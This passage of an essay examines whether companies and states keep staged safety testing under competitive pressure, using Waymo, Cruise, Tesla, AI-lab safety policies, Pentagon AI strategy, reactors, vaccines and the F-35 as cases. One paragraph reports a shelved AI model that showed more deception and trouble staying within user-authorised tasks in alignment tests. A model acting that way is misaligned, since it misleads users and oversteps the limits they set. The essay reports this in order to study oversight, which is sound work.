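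The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban followed construction zone incidents that happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrections, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported. Waymo suspended freeway rides in every other state the same day, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). It may still test on freeways outside California with trained staff at the wheel. On 19 November it filed a recall for the fault, although it did not yet have a repair, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported.

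In May Waymo had halted freeway trips a day after seven incursions. In November it kept running them for six days after the first of the two incidents that the DMV cited, and its cars entered closed lanes three more times before the state intervened. Waymo then went further than the order required by also suspending freeway trips in Phoenix and Miami, where California has no authority, but it did so only after the California regulator had acted. Koopman said the order was firmer than regulators' earlier actions, and told reporters that losing freeways would hurt Waymo's airport business most, according to WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

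A small canary release would probably have missed this fault. Eleven incidents in 40 days, across about 4,500 cars, is one every three or four days. If Waymo had put the repaired software on 1% of the fleet first, those 45 cars would have had one such incident in about a year. The incidents also came in clusters, with three cars at one closure and seven in one day, as expected from cars that run the same software. Waiting longer with a small group would have achieved little, and Waymo could have learned much more by testing the repaired cars on a track with lanes closed in many different ways.

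It is also unclear how much of the hurry came from competition. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) calls Waymo the "virtually undisputed leader" in robotaxis, with Tesla and Amazon's Zoox behind it. A company that far ahead can pause with less risk of losing its lead, which may be why Waymo did so readily in May. Its reasons to resume quickly, such as airport fares and a growth target, would exist even without a rival.

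### What the crash figures leave out

Waymo's defenders and its critics both cite its safety record. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes up to June 2026 than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. The IIHS, which insurers fund, found similar results in a smaller sample, with 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The results varied by city, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

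By Waymo's figures, its cars avoid about three injury crashes for every million miles they drive in place of people. Slowing the rollout on city streets therefore means more injury crashes, at least if the passengers would otherwise have been in ordinary cars. California's order avoids most of that increase by leaving the streets open.

The figures give almost no evidence about freeway driving. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, and the IIHS used data from 2021 to 2024, before Waymo took riders on freeways. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

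Crash rates also leave out near misses, such as a car entering a closed lane without hitting anything. At the time of the June recall, federal data listed four Waymo incidents on or near freeways around Phoenix. None were in a construction zone, although six cars had already driven into such zones there. If Waymo's gate had depended on crash rates alone, the cars would have passed it.

Raw crash totals mislead in the other direction. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving self-driving vehicles in California this year, but Waymo also runs most of the state's robotaxis. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes David Harkey, the head of the IIHS, warning that current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

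### Uber and Cruise

Uber was far behind its rival in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what went wrong. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for when Uber's own system was driving. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

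The NTSB blamed the inattentive driver and Uber's poor safety culture, and did not list competition or deadlines among the causes. The evidence of hurry comes from a newspaper investigation, Wakabayashi's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash* (2018), which reported that Uber's team was under pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of the year. Its cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions by the safety driver, while Waymo reported an average of nearly 5,600 miles in California. In the racing models, a company that far behind has the strongest motive to gamble. Uber did remove a safeguard, the second person in the car, while it was behind, but the reports do not establish that it did so to catch up.

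Uber stopped testing in every city after the crash, a week before Arizona suspended its permission to test there.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was a much closer rival to Waymo. California approved both companies for paid driverless service throughout San Francisco on the same day in August 2023. On 2 October, a car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Agencies found that Cruise had not been open with them about the dragging, according to CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024). California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise withdrew the cars it still had running in other states.

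A law firm hired to investigate how Cruise had handled the October accident blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Its findings are therefore weak evidence on whether the company had expanded too fast. The DMV already thought Cruise had done so in August, when it asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire engine. Cruise agreed, but the October accident still happened with the smaller fleet.

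General Motors stopped funding Cruise, its robotaxi business, in December 2024, which left Waymo with one fewer serious competitor. This supports the argument that recklessness hurts a company, but the harm to Cruise came from a regulator withdrawing its permits, not from passengers leaving.

### Tesla starts small and stays hard to measure

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with invited riders, a handful of cars and an employee in each. It still relied on people in the cars when Waymo opened its freeway service that November, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. In January 2026 Tesla began removing the employees, starting with a few cars. By November 2026 it had launched the Cybercab in Austin, a two-seater designed without a steering wheel or pedals. The federal road safety regulator opened an investigation the day after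 the launch.

So far Tesla has not halted its rollout, and neither has a regulator, since an investigation leaves the cars on the road. In Tesla's favour, its pilot was small and it removed staff gradually. But outsiders can't see how it decides when to move to the next stage. Companies have to report crashes but not their driverless miles. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and the IIHS could not calculate a comparable crash rate for any other company.

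Tesla could also expand in a way Waymo can't, by updating the software in the millions of cars it has sold to the public. It has long said that such an update will let them drive themselves. If it releases the update to everyone at once, the few cars in Austin will have been the only stage before mass use. A rival that depends on building its own fleet would have more reason to hurry.

### Promises with a way out

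AI laboratories have planned for close rivals in their safety policies. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it used the exception, it would say publicly how dangerous AI systems had become and press the US government to regulate.

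OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is looser, because the company's adoption of its own measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

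These clauses follow much the same logic as Karnofsky's case for deploying before a careless rival does, and they have the same weakness. Each company judges its rival for itself, so two companies with such clauses can each cite the other as a reason to drop its commitments.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further, revising its policy so that it will delay development and deployment of a potentially catastrophic model only for as long as it believes it has a "significant lead", as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported. Anthropic argued that pausing alone, while less careful developers carried on, could make the world less safe. The commitment therefore applies while a large lead limits the competitive harm of a delay, and lapses as a rival draws level and that harm grows.

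Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, blames the companies for the race. He told Axios that they spent years stalling regulation when they could have pushed to make their voluntary promises law. He thinks all the laboratories give in to the incentives, and that Anthropic is the most striking case because it talked most about safety.

A dispute with the Pentagon at about the same time showed that a company can lose business to a rival by refusing a customer's terms. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of them. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of the same concerns, though critics thought its agreement left wide room for military use. Anthropic's refusal also won it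 some public support, and its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days.

### The delays of autumn 2026

Later that year, the laboratories seem to have acted better than they had promised. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The problems included more deception and trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. Such faults are especially important to catch before a model controls machinery.

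The gate worked. OpenAI set a standard, the model failed it, and the company cancelled a planned release even though it had strong competitors in the market. But a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026), so customers waited only about a month longer than planned for a new flagship. When new models follow one another that quickly, a company loses little by dropping one. In a fast takeoff it would lose even less by dropping a model, but more by putting any single model through a six-month trial.

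Anthropic delayed an earlier stage of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

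As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model in capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful. This adds a stage at the point where a fast takeoff would speed itself up. Two weeks is enough to run many tests, but too short to reveal how a model behaves over months of work. The company would also give up more by waiting as AI progress sped up. If AI were advancing at ten times today's pace, 14 days would cover nearly five months of what is now normal progress, a delay that would matter to a company that feared a close rival.

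In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. This is probably partly because Anthropic's other research continues, as does everyone else's.

The estimate measures the benefit to the world. Anthropic's own loss could be much larger, because only its schedule would slip by the six weeks. The racing models centre on this problem.

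Anthropic still chose to wait, though nobody forced it to. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that asked for binding rules on every frontier laboratory. A cynic could call the delay advertising, since a company that has already slowed down is more persuasive when it asks others to, but a company that only wanted to race would be unlikely to campaign for rules that would slow it too. A fairer objection is that both companies chose their own tests and their own delays. OpenAI has said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, but outsiders have no list of the models that did poorly on a test and were still released on schedule.

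### From a model release to a robot pilot

The laboratories' record is evidence that a company with capable rivals can rule that its own product falls short and miss a release date. To do the same, a robot maker needs what OpenAI needed: a standard it set beforehand, people whose job is to apply it, and managers who accept a bad result.

OpenAI could hold back one model and keep selling the others, but a company that decides its robot isn't ready for the next stage may have a finished factory, a warehouse full of parts and workers with nothing to assemble. It may have better software within a month, but it can't have a better arm by then.

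Physical-world pilots can also take longer than laboratory tests. A laboratory can run a model through thousands of test conversations in an afternoon and repeat them after each repair. Waymo's freeway fault depended on real closures, and cars with the repaired software drove for months before the DMV concluded that the repair had failed. A company that is willing to wait two weeks for laboratory tests might therefore not be willing to wait two seasons for a pilot.

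All the laboratories' delays also came before customers had the product. Waymo had to withdraw something riders were already using, which is harder, and it did so within a day in May. It could act that quickly because it owns its cars and can restrict them centrally. It had put new software on nearly 3,900 of them in two weeks. A maker that had sold robots to thousands of households would have to ask customers to give up machines they had paid for, and might be unable to reach some of the machines.

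Waymo's case also supports the idea that physical deployment is harder to hide than research. Passengers and passers-by filmed its cars' mistakes, and the DMV could act on what happened on the road.

### What to watch next

Waymo must satisfy the California DMV that its corrections work before it returns to the freeways there. In Arizona, Texas and Florida, it suspended freeway rides itself and can presumably resume them when it likes. If it waits in those states until it has evidence that would also satisfy California, that will be a good sign that it keeps its stages voluntarily. If it resumes there earlier, soon after Tesla or Zoox opens a freeway service, competition will be the most likely reason.

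For a firmer answer, researchers would need a record of each decision to expand, showing the test the company had set, the result, and the planned and actual dates of expansion. They could then compare decisions made when a rival was close with decisions the same company made when it was comfortably ahead. If companies loosened their tests or shortened their trials mainly when a rival was close, that would be good evidence for the racing view. If they did so just as much when they were comfortably ahead, the cause would be their own impatience, and an agreement between rivals would not fix it.

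The laboratories could provide the same evidence sooner, because they release models more often than companies launch robots. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a convenient test, and it will be most informative the first time a competitor releases a clearly stronger model during that wait.

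## Do states keep test stages when they race?

California could bar Waymo from its freeways because the regulator had no stake in the company's growth target. But when a government is racing, the officials who set the test stages usually answer to the leader who wants the product sooner.

### The Pentagon's thirty-day rule

In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to remove, and staff must weigh risks as if the country were at war. A new Barrier Removal Board meets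 monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

Hegseth justified the hurry by asserting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

There is a good case for removing some of the old barriers. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) criticises the strategy but says many of them should have gone long ago. Permission to run a system on a military network can take 12 to 18 months. If suppliers release a new model every three months, a model approved after a year is already four releases behind.

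But Hegseth makes one judgement about very different uses of AI. The strategy gives AI models to three million staff, most of whom will use them for office work, where a mistake usually does little harm and is easy to correct. It also covers AI agents for planning campaigns and carrying out strikes. The break-even risk for skipping a test is much lower for these agents, because nobody can reverse a strike.

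The strategy does call for trials, with AI in operators' hands and feedback "within days not years". However, it requires the AI office to measure speed of deployment, use and effect on missions, but not accidents or errors. The procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman told WashingtonExec (2026) that 30 days was an extraordinary pace for a department that had spent years building its testing frameworks. She also noted that the strategy doesn't mention safeguards to replace the ones the board waives.

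Thirty days is enough to find common faults. Suppose testers can stage 20 realistic target identifications every day for the whole month. If the model makes no serious error in those 600 trials, its serious-error rate could still be as high as 0.5% under the 3/n rule. Kane and Chaudhry report that Maven, the military's main AI targeting programme, has processed as many as 5,000 targets in a day. At that pace, a 0.5% rate would mean 25 serious errors a day for people to catch.

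It is less clear that a close rival caused the hurry. Hegseth wanted the military to "build on its lead", so by the department's own account it was ahead when it relaxed its tests. In the racing models, a comfortable leader has the least reason to relax its tests.

### What became of the tests

The department had already shrunk its independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in May 2025. The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of weapons programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems* (2026) lists cancelled and merged programmes among the reasons, so some of that drop was harmless. But the remaining staff told GAO that they each had more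 programmes to watch, some in fields they did not know, and that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults.

Hegseth had told the office to drop any work that the law did not require. The Barrier Removal Board works on the same principle. Tests of major weapons programmes have some protection because Congress wrote the rules for them into law. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require the office to oversee fast-track and classified programmes too. Tests of new AI systems are especially easy to drop, because most of the rules for them are department policy.

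President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, put more weight on testing. It repeated the call to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but made assurance one of its four pillars. It required national security agencies to test their AI and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Officials were given 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods for review. The memorandum also called for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

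In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, two former officials disagree about how much the memorandum will achieve. Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks it requires speed and safeguards together, though a standard is only as good as the means of checking it. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits, but questions whether anyone will trust this administration to carry it out. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum neither names an office to do the assurance work nor funds that work.

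The Pentagon's responsible-AI division, which had taken on the job, had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to a GAO finding reported in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. Congress had also authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had set up none of them, although all three deadlines had passed.

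The push for speed was also behind schedule. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the strategy's seven showcase projects.

Meanwhile, Kane and Chaudhry report that US forces used Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. In the latest public test of Maven, in 2024, it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. It may have improved a great deal since. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders make every decision. The Bloomberg story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also describes a revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, which envisages AI starting actions while people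 monitor it. The doctrine gives rivals' progress in AI as one reason the military may need fully autonomous systems.

In September three Democratic senators asked for investigations into two reported failures of US military AI, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. In one, a targeting platform allegedly relied on outdated map data in a strike on the Iranian city of Minab. In the other, false information from an AI allegedly led to a military operation that commanders then called off. Neither has been established as an AI failure. Kane and Chaudhry think the evidence on a strike that hit an Iranian school points to wider faults in American targeting, including old intelligence and unconnected databases.

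Some checks remain, and the Pentagon has added others. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September, a person has had to review and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical code. In October the leaders of Project Agincourt, a programme to speed up the adoption of military robots, promised that results from "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This is a form of staged rollout, but if combat serves as a trial, civilians near the fighting share the risk.

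The memorandum also ordered that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, be updated within 90 days. The 2023 version requires realistic testing, and many autonomous weapons must also pass a review by senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when military need is urgent. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops, and warned that an accident with a hastily fielded system could lose the United States its access to foreign bases. Armies therefore have their own reasons to test. Even after decades of testing, Patriot air defence batteries running largely automatically shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew.

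The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. An army has good reason to insist on this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off its equipment during a battle. But the requirement also makes a deployment harder to stop. Waymo decided for itself to withdraw its freeway service in May, while a military supplier that discovered a dangerous fault would need the government's approval to withdraw its system.

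Outsiders will also find it harder to learn what the tests found. On 30 July the test office moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports to a network that only people with military credentials can use, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon restricts access to weapons testing reports* (2026). The department said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into a profile of American weaknesses. That danger is real, and Congress still receives the reports. But Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to publish them. Voters can no longer check whether the department fixed the faults its testers found.

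### Reactors by the Fourth of July

In May 2025 Trump set a goal of having three new experimental nuclear reactors "go critical", or sustain a chain reaction, by 4 July 2026, America's 250th birthday. The Department of Energy started a pilot programme to help companies do this, and they met the goal four days early.

| Company and reactor | Site | Progress by 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Antares, Mark-0 | Idaho National Laboratory | Critical at zero power on 4 June |
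| Valar Atomics, Ward 250 | Utah desert | Critical on 18 June, then tens of kilowatts of heat |
| Deployable Energy, Unity | Idaho National Laboratory | Critical at zero power on 30 June |
| Aalo | | Expected to go critical that week |

The Department of Energy (2026) announced the third start-up, that of Unity, on 1 July. Unity was part of a successor to the pilot programme but counted towards the president's goal. Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer at a company outside the programme, said in Boise State Public Radio's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026) that the industry had basically never done anything this fast.

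Despite the hurry, the companies kept the physical test stages. Engineers first run a reactor at zero power, with a chain reaction so weak that it gives off almost no heat. They can then compare the core's behavior with their calculations while there is little heat to remove and little radioactive waste inside. Next they let the reactor produce a little heat, and only later run it at full power. None of the three had reached full power by the deadline.

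Supporters argue that the programme restored a test stage the industry had been skipping. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* says that many nuclear developers went directly from designs and component tests to a full-size commercial plant. Unsolved problems then appeared where they were most expensive, as happened during construction of two large reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. A small test reactor exposes parts that do not fit and procedures that do not work before a customer is waiting for electricity. On this view, the deadline forced companies to run a pilot they might otherwise have postponed for years.

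The government saved time by removing outside checks. The companies needed approval from the Energy Department, which was running the programme, instead of a licence from the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The department rewrote its safety and security standards, and Boise State Public Radio reports that it consulted the companies but not the public. The department also exempted the reactors from environmental review. It says the rules it cut were unnecessary and that safety has not suffered.

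Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the race "essentially an exercise in public relations" that discards decades of safety lessons. More specifically, he worries that weaker security and environmental monitoring standards will carry over to mass-produced reactors across the country. *Breakthrough Journal* concedes that the date was partly for show and met no particular need, but replies that companies would not build a reactor just for publicity.

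Both sides have a point, because staged testing and outside review protect different people. A company that rushes its first core to full power may wreck the core and lose its investors, so it has good reason to test at zero power first. Environmental reviews and public hearings mainly protect people who live nearby. The company gains little from them, and a department that has promised the president three reactors by July has a reason to skip them.

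The three reactor start-ups so far are also weak evidence about accidents. Even if the different designs counted as repeated trials of one system, three successes would rule out only a failure rate above 63%, at 95% confidence. The lighter rules will face a harder test when companies want to build many reactors. Radiant, another company with a reactor at the Idaho laboratory, did not expect it to go critical by the deadline but had already broken ground on a factory meant to make about 50 reactors a year. If a fault took two years of operation to appear, the factory could have built about 100 reactors by then. Commercial plants will normally still need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so there will be an independent review between the prototype and commercial use.

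### Vaccines before the results

Like China, Russia did not wait for phase 3 results. It registered its COVID-19 vaccine on 11 August 2020, after trials in 76 volunteers, and named it Sputnik V after the satellite that beat the Americans into space. None of the volunteers had a serious reaction, but by the 3/n rule the true rate of serious reactions could still have been almost 4%. Moscow began vaccinating teachers, doctors and social workers in December, while phase 3 was still under way.

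Sputnik V seems to have worked despite its early registration. Interim phase 3 results, published in *The Lancet* in February 2021, put its efficacy at 91.6%, and no common serious harm emerged. But outside scientists found inconsistencies in the published numbers, and the developers did not share the underlying data. The World Health Organization never approved the vaccine for emergency use, partly because its inspectors found problems at a Russian factory. In a poll in early 2021 by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, about six in ten Russians said they did not want the vaccine. By the end of that year, fewer than half of Russians were fully vaccinated. Many Russians distrusted official medicine long before 2020, so the early registration can explain only part of this reluctance.

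China authorised one vaccine for its armed forces in June 2020 and began emergency use among medical workers and other exposed groups in July. It had given about 1.5 million doses by the end of November. China had too few infections for a phase 3 trial, so its companies ran theirs abroad. The state-owned company Sinopharm reported 79% efficacy in December. Sinovac's vaccine, which China had also given early, was only about 51% effective against symptomatic illness in a trial of Brazilian health workers, though it protected much better against severe disease. The World Health Organization approved both vaccines for emergency use in 2021.

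Both countries kept phase 3 but overlapped it with public use. They did this far more loosely than the United States, because they began public use without any efficacy results. Both had a strong reason to finish the trials, since they wanted to sell or donate the vaccines abroad, where regulators would ask for evidence. But the overlap weakened protection for the first people vaccinated, who took an unproven product while healthy. Some of them, such as soldiers and employees of state companies, may have found it hard to refuse.

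### Building the F-35 while testing it

The F-35 fighter is the best-known case of a state starting mass production before testing had finished. The Pentagon signed the first production contract in 2007, within months of the first flight. In 2013 GAO reported that the Pentagon planned to buy 289 aircraft for $57.8 billion before developmental flight testing ended. Testing kept exposing faults, and the manufacturer had to repair aircraft it had already built, at a cost GAO put at about $1.7 billion.

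That is roughly 3% of the purchase price, but it counts only the known repairs to early aircraft. It leaves out the delays and the cost of flying jets that could not yet do their job. In 2012, Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of procurement, called the decision to start production so early "acquisition malpractice". He said officials had trusted their computer models to predict how the aircraft would behave, so they expected flight tests to turn up few problems. A robot maker that relied on simulation to skip a pilot deployment would be taking the same risk.

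Production before final approval also made that approval less meaningful. The Pentagon did not approve full-rate production of the F-35 until March 2024, when the manufacturer had already delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft. By then the United States and its allies could hardly cancel the programme. The Pentagon could still delay deliveries. For a year from July 2023 it refused to accept new jets because a hardware and software upgrade was not ready, but the manufacturer kept building them and parked them.

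Competition was not the main cause of the overlap, because no rival had a comparable fighter in service in 2007. The testers still kept testing and GAO kept publishing what they found, which is how the public learned the cost. This year, defence officials blocked the public release of GAO's annual F-35 report for the first time in more than 20 years, according to *The Straits Times*.

### China adds a gate

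Chinese carmakers competed fiercely in early 2025. In February the largest, BYD, announced that it would put its driver-assistance system into nearly all its models at no extra charge, including one that cost under $10,000. Rivals hurried to match it, and several tested new software on their customers.

On 29 March a Xiaomi SU7 sedan was travelling at 116 kilometres an hour on an expressway in Anhui province, with driver assistance on, when it came to a lane closed for roadworks. The system warned the driver, who took over, but seconds later the car hit a concrete barrier, killing three university students.

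At a meeting on 16 April, the industry ministry told about 60 representatives of carmakers and suppliers to stop testing unfinished driver-assistance features on customers and to stop advertising the systems as "autonomous" or "smart" driving. A notice that the ministry and the market regulator had issued in February, before the crash, already required carmakers to file software updates with the authorities before sending them to cars. That requirement directly addresses the danger that an overnight update will turn a small trial into mass use. In September the ministry published draft mandatory safety standards for driver-assistance systems, planned to apply from 2027.

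In December 2025 China gave its first permits for cars that drive themselves without the person at the wheel having to watch the road constantly. It approved two models, each on named stretches of road, with speed limits of 50 and 80 kilometres an hour. China therefore made its companies return to small stages even though it sees itself in a technological race with the United States.

This is good evidence that racing states don't always remove test stages, but it comes from a favourable case. The companies were racing mainly against each other, so a rule that bound all of them put none at a disadvantage. Chinese carmakers were also well ahead of most foreign rivals in their home market, so Beijing risked little by slowing them. The people killed were ordinary customers, and news of their deaths spread quickly on social media and threatened sales of a product that the government wants to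 export. None of these conditions would hold for a secret weapon, or for a Chinese laboratory a month behind its American counterpart.

### Whose gates survive a close race

In most of these cases, the state kept the tests its own programme needed. Reactor companies did zero-power tests because a ruined core would end the project, and Russia and China finished phase 3 trials partly because foreign buyers wanted the results. The Pentagon says robots must be shown to work before it buys more. Checks that mainly protect other people, including environmental review, public consultation and independent test reports, were kept less often. China's driver-assistance rules are the clearest exception.

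The pattern rests on a handful of cases, and a rival was close in few of them. The vaccine race is the only case in which several states were clearly within months of each other, and they were also under pressure from a pandemic. A proper test would compare many state programmes by how close each state believed its rival was, as with company decisions. Researchers would also record whom each gate mainly protected, whether a statute required it, and whether the state kept, shortened or dropped it. The racing view would be stronger if states dropped the gates that protect bystanders mainly when a rival was close, and weaker if they dropped them just as readily when ahead, as the Pentagon believed it was in January.

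Some evidence should come soon. The revised directive on autonomous weapons will either keep realistic testing and senior review or make them easier to waive. Project Agincourt will have to decide which robots to buy in quantity, and its choice should show whether it counts harm to civilians as a failure or judges the robots only on whether they won. In the reactor programme, the first companies to sell reactors will face either the commission's usual safety review and public hearings or a shorter process that relies on the Energy Department's approval. If an American company begins to sell cars in China that clearly drive better, the ministry will have to decide whether to hold carmakers to the new limits.

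## What could enforce the stages

A stage that mainly protects people other than the developer is likely to survive only if the developer benefits from waiting or someone else has stop power, which is the legal or technical ability to halt a deployment without the developer's consent.

### Permits by stage

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has unusually strong power to stop self-driving vehicles. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three permits that a company must get in order. The company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies for commercial deployment. A light vehicle must cover 50,000 miles in each testing phase, and a heavy truck 500,000. The company must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the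 vehicle and the way the company runs it are safe.

The mileage requirement is a low bar. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash are still consistent with up to 60 such crashes per million miles, about 16 times the rate of human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates. A hundred cars driving 200 miles a day would finish a phase in two and a half days. Most of the protection and most of the delay therefore come from officials reviewing the safety case. The safety case must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to judge it, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Before allowing deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", but the rules don't define that term.

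The DMV can act much faster once a vehicle is on the road. It can revoke a permit over an imminent hazard, or limit a company's fleet size, its cars' speed, or the areas and weather they drive in. A partial limit, such as November's freeway ban on Waymo, is easier to impose than a full ban because the public loses less.

A permit system also needs a rule for what happens when officials run out of time. In California a company without a permit has to wait. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework for frontier AI under which the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block one. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release its model. In a fast takeoff, when new models arrive faster than officials can test them, developers could release models because CAISI lacked the staff to evaluate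 them in time.

California's version is more likely to fail politically. If rivals elsewhere expand while the state's officials are still doing their reviews, pressure to scrap the permits will grow. Covington reports that leading state and federal policymakers have already promised to overturn the new rules and the Teamsters union has vowed to sue.

Most robots have no such required stages. MLex (2026), reporting on an AI summit in Singapore, found that governments had written most AI rules for online harms such as biased answers. The transport company Grab said at the summit that it tests its delivery robots in simulation, then tries a few machines before deploying hundreds. Grab apparently chose this staged rollout itself.

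### Caps and remote limits

A cap on fleet size limits the damage even when tests have missed a fault. A regulator could base the cap on the robots' accident record. Suppose officials will accept at most H serious accidents in the next stage, which lasts D days, and the robots have completed n robot-days without one. The true accident rate is then at most about 3/n per robot-day, so the largest acceptable fleet is H × n/(3D). With H = 30, D = 100 and n = 100,000, the cap is 10,000 robots. The maker would know in advance how many robots it could deploy after a trial with no serious accidents. The formula assumes that accidents are independent and that harm appears immediately. Officials would need a much lower cap for a fault that could affect every robot together, or for harm that appears late.

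Limits on where machines may operate can take effect within minutes. California's emergency officials can now send self-driving car companies a message that closes an area, and the companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. Vermeer and colleagues suggest building similar controls into robots. Receivers would make robots obey keep-away signals from sensitive sites. A remote shutdown would make a faulty robot avoid people as its first priority and critical infrastructure as its second, then go somewhere safe to wait for repair. These controls help only after someone has noticed a fault, and an attacker who learned to imitate the signals could misuse them.

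A regulator could slow a bad update by holding one of two digital keys. A robot would install new software only if both the maker and the regulator had signed it, and the regulator would sign for 1% of the fleet first. Officials would have to be on call day and night for urgent security patches. In a war, the government that holds the second key might sign every update.

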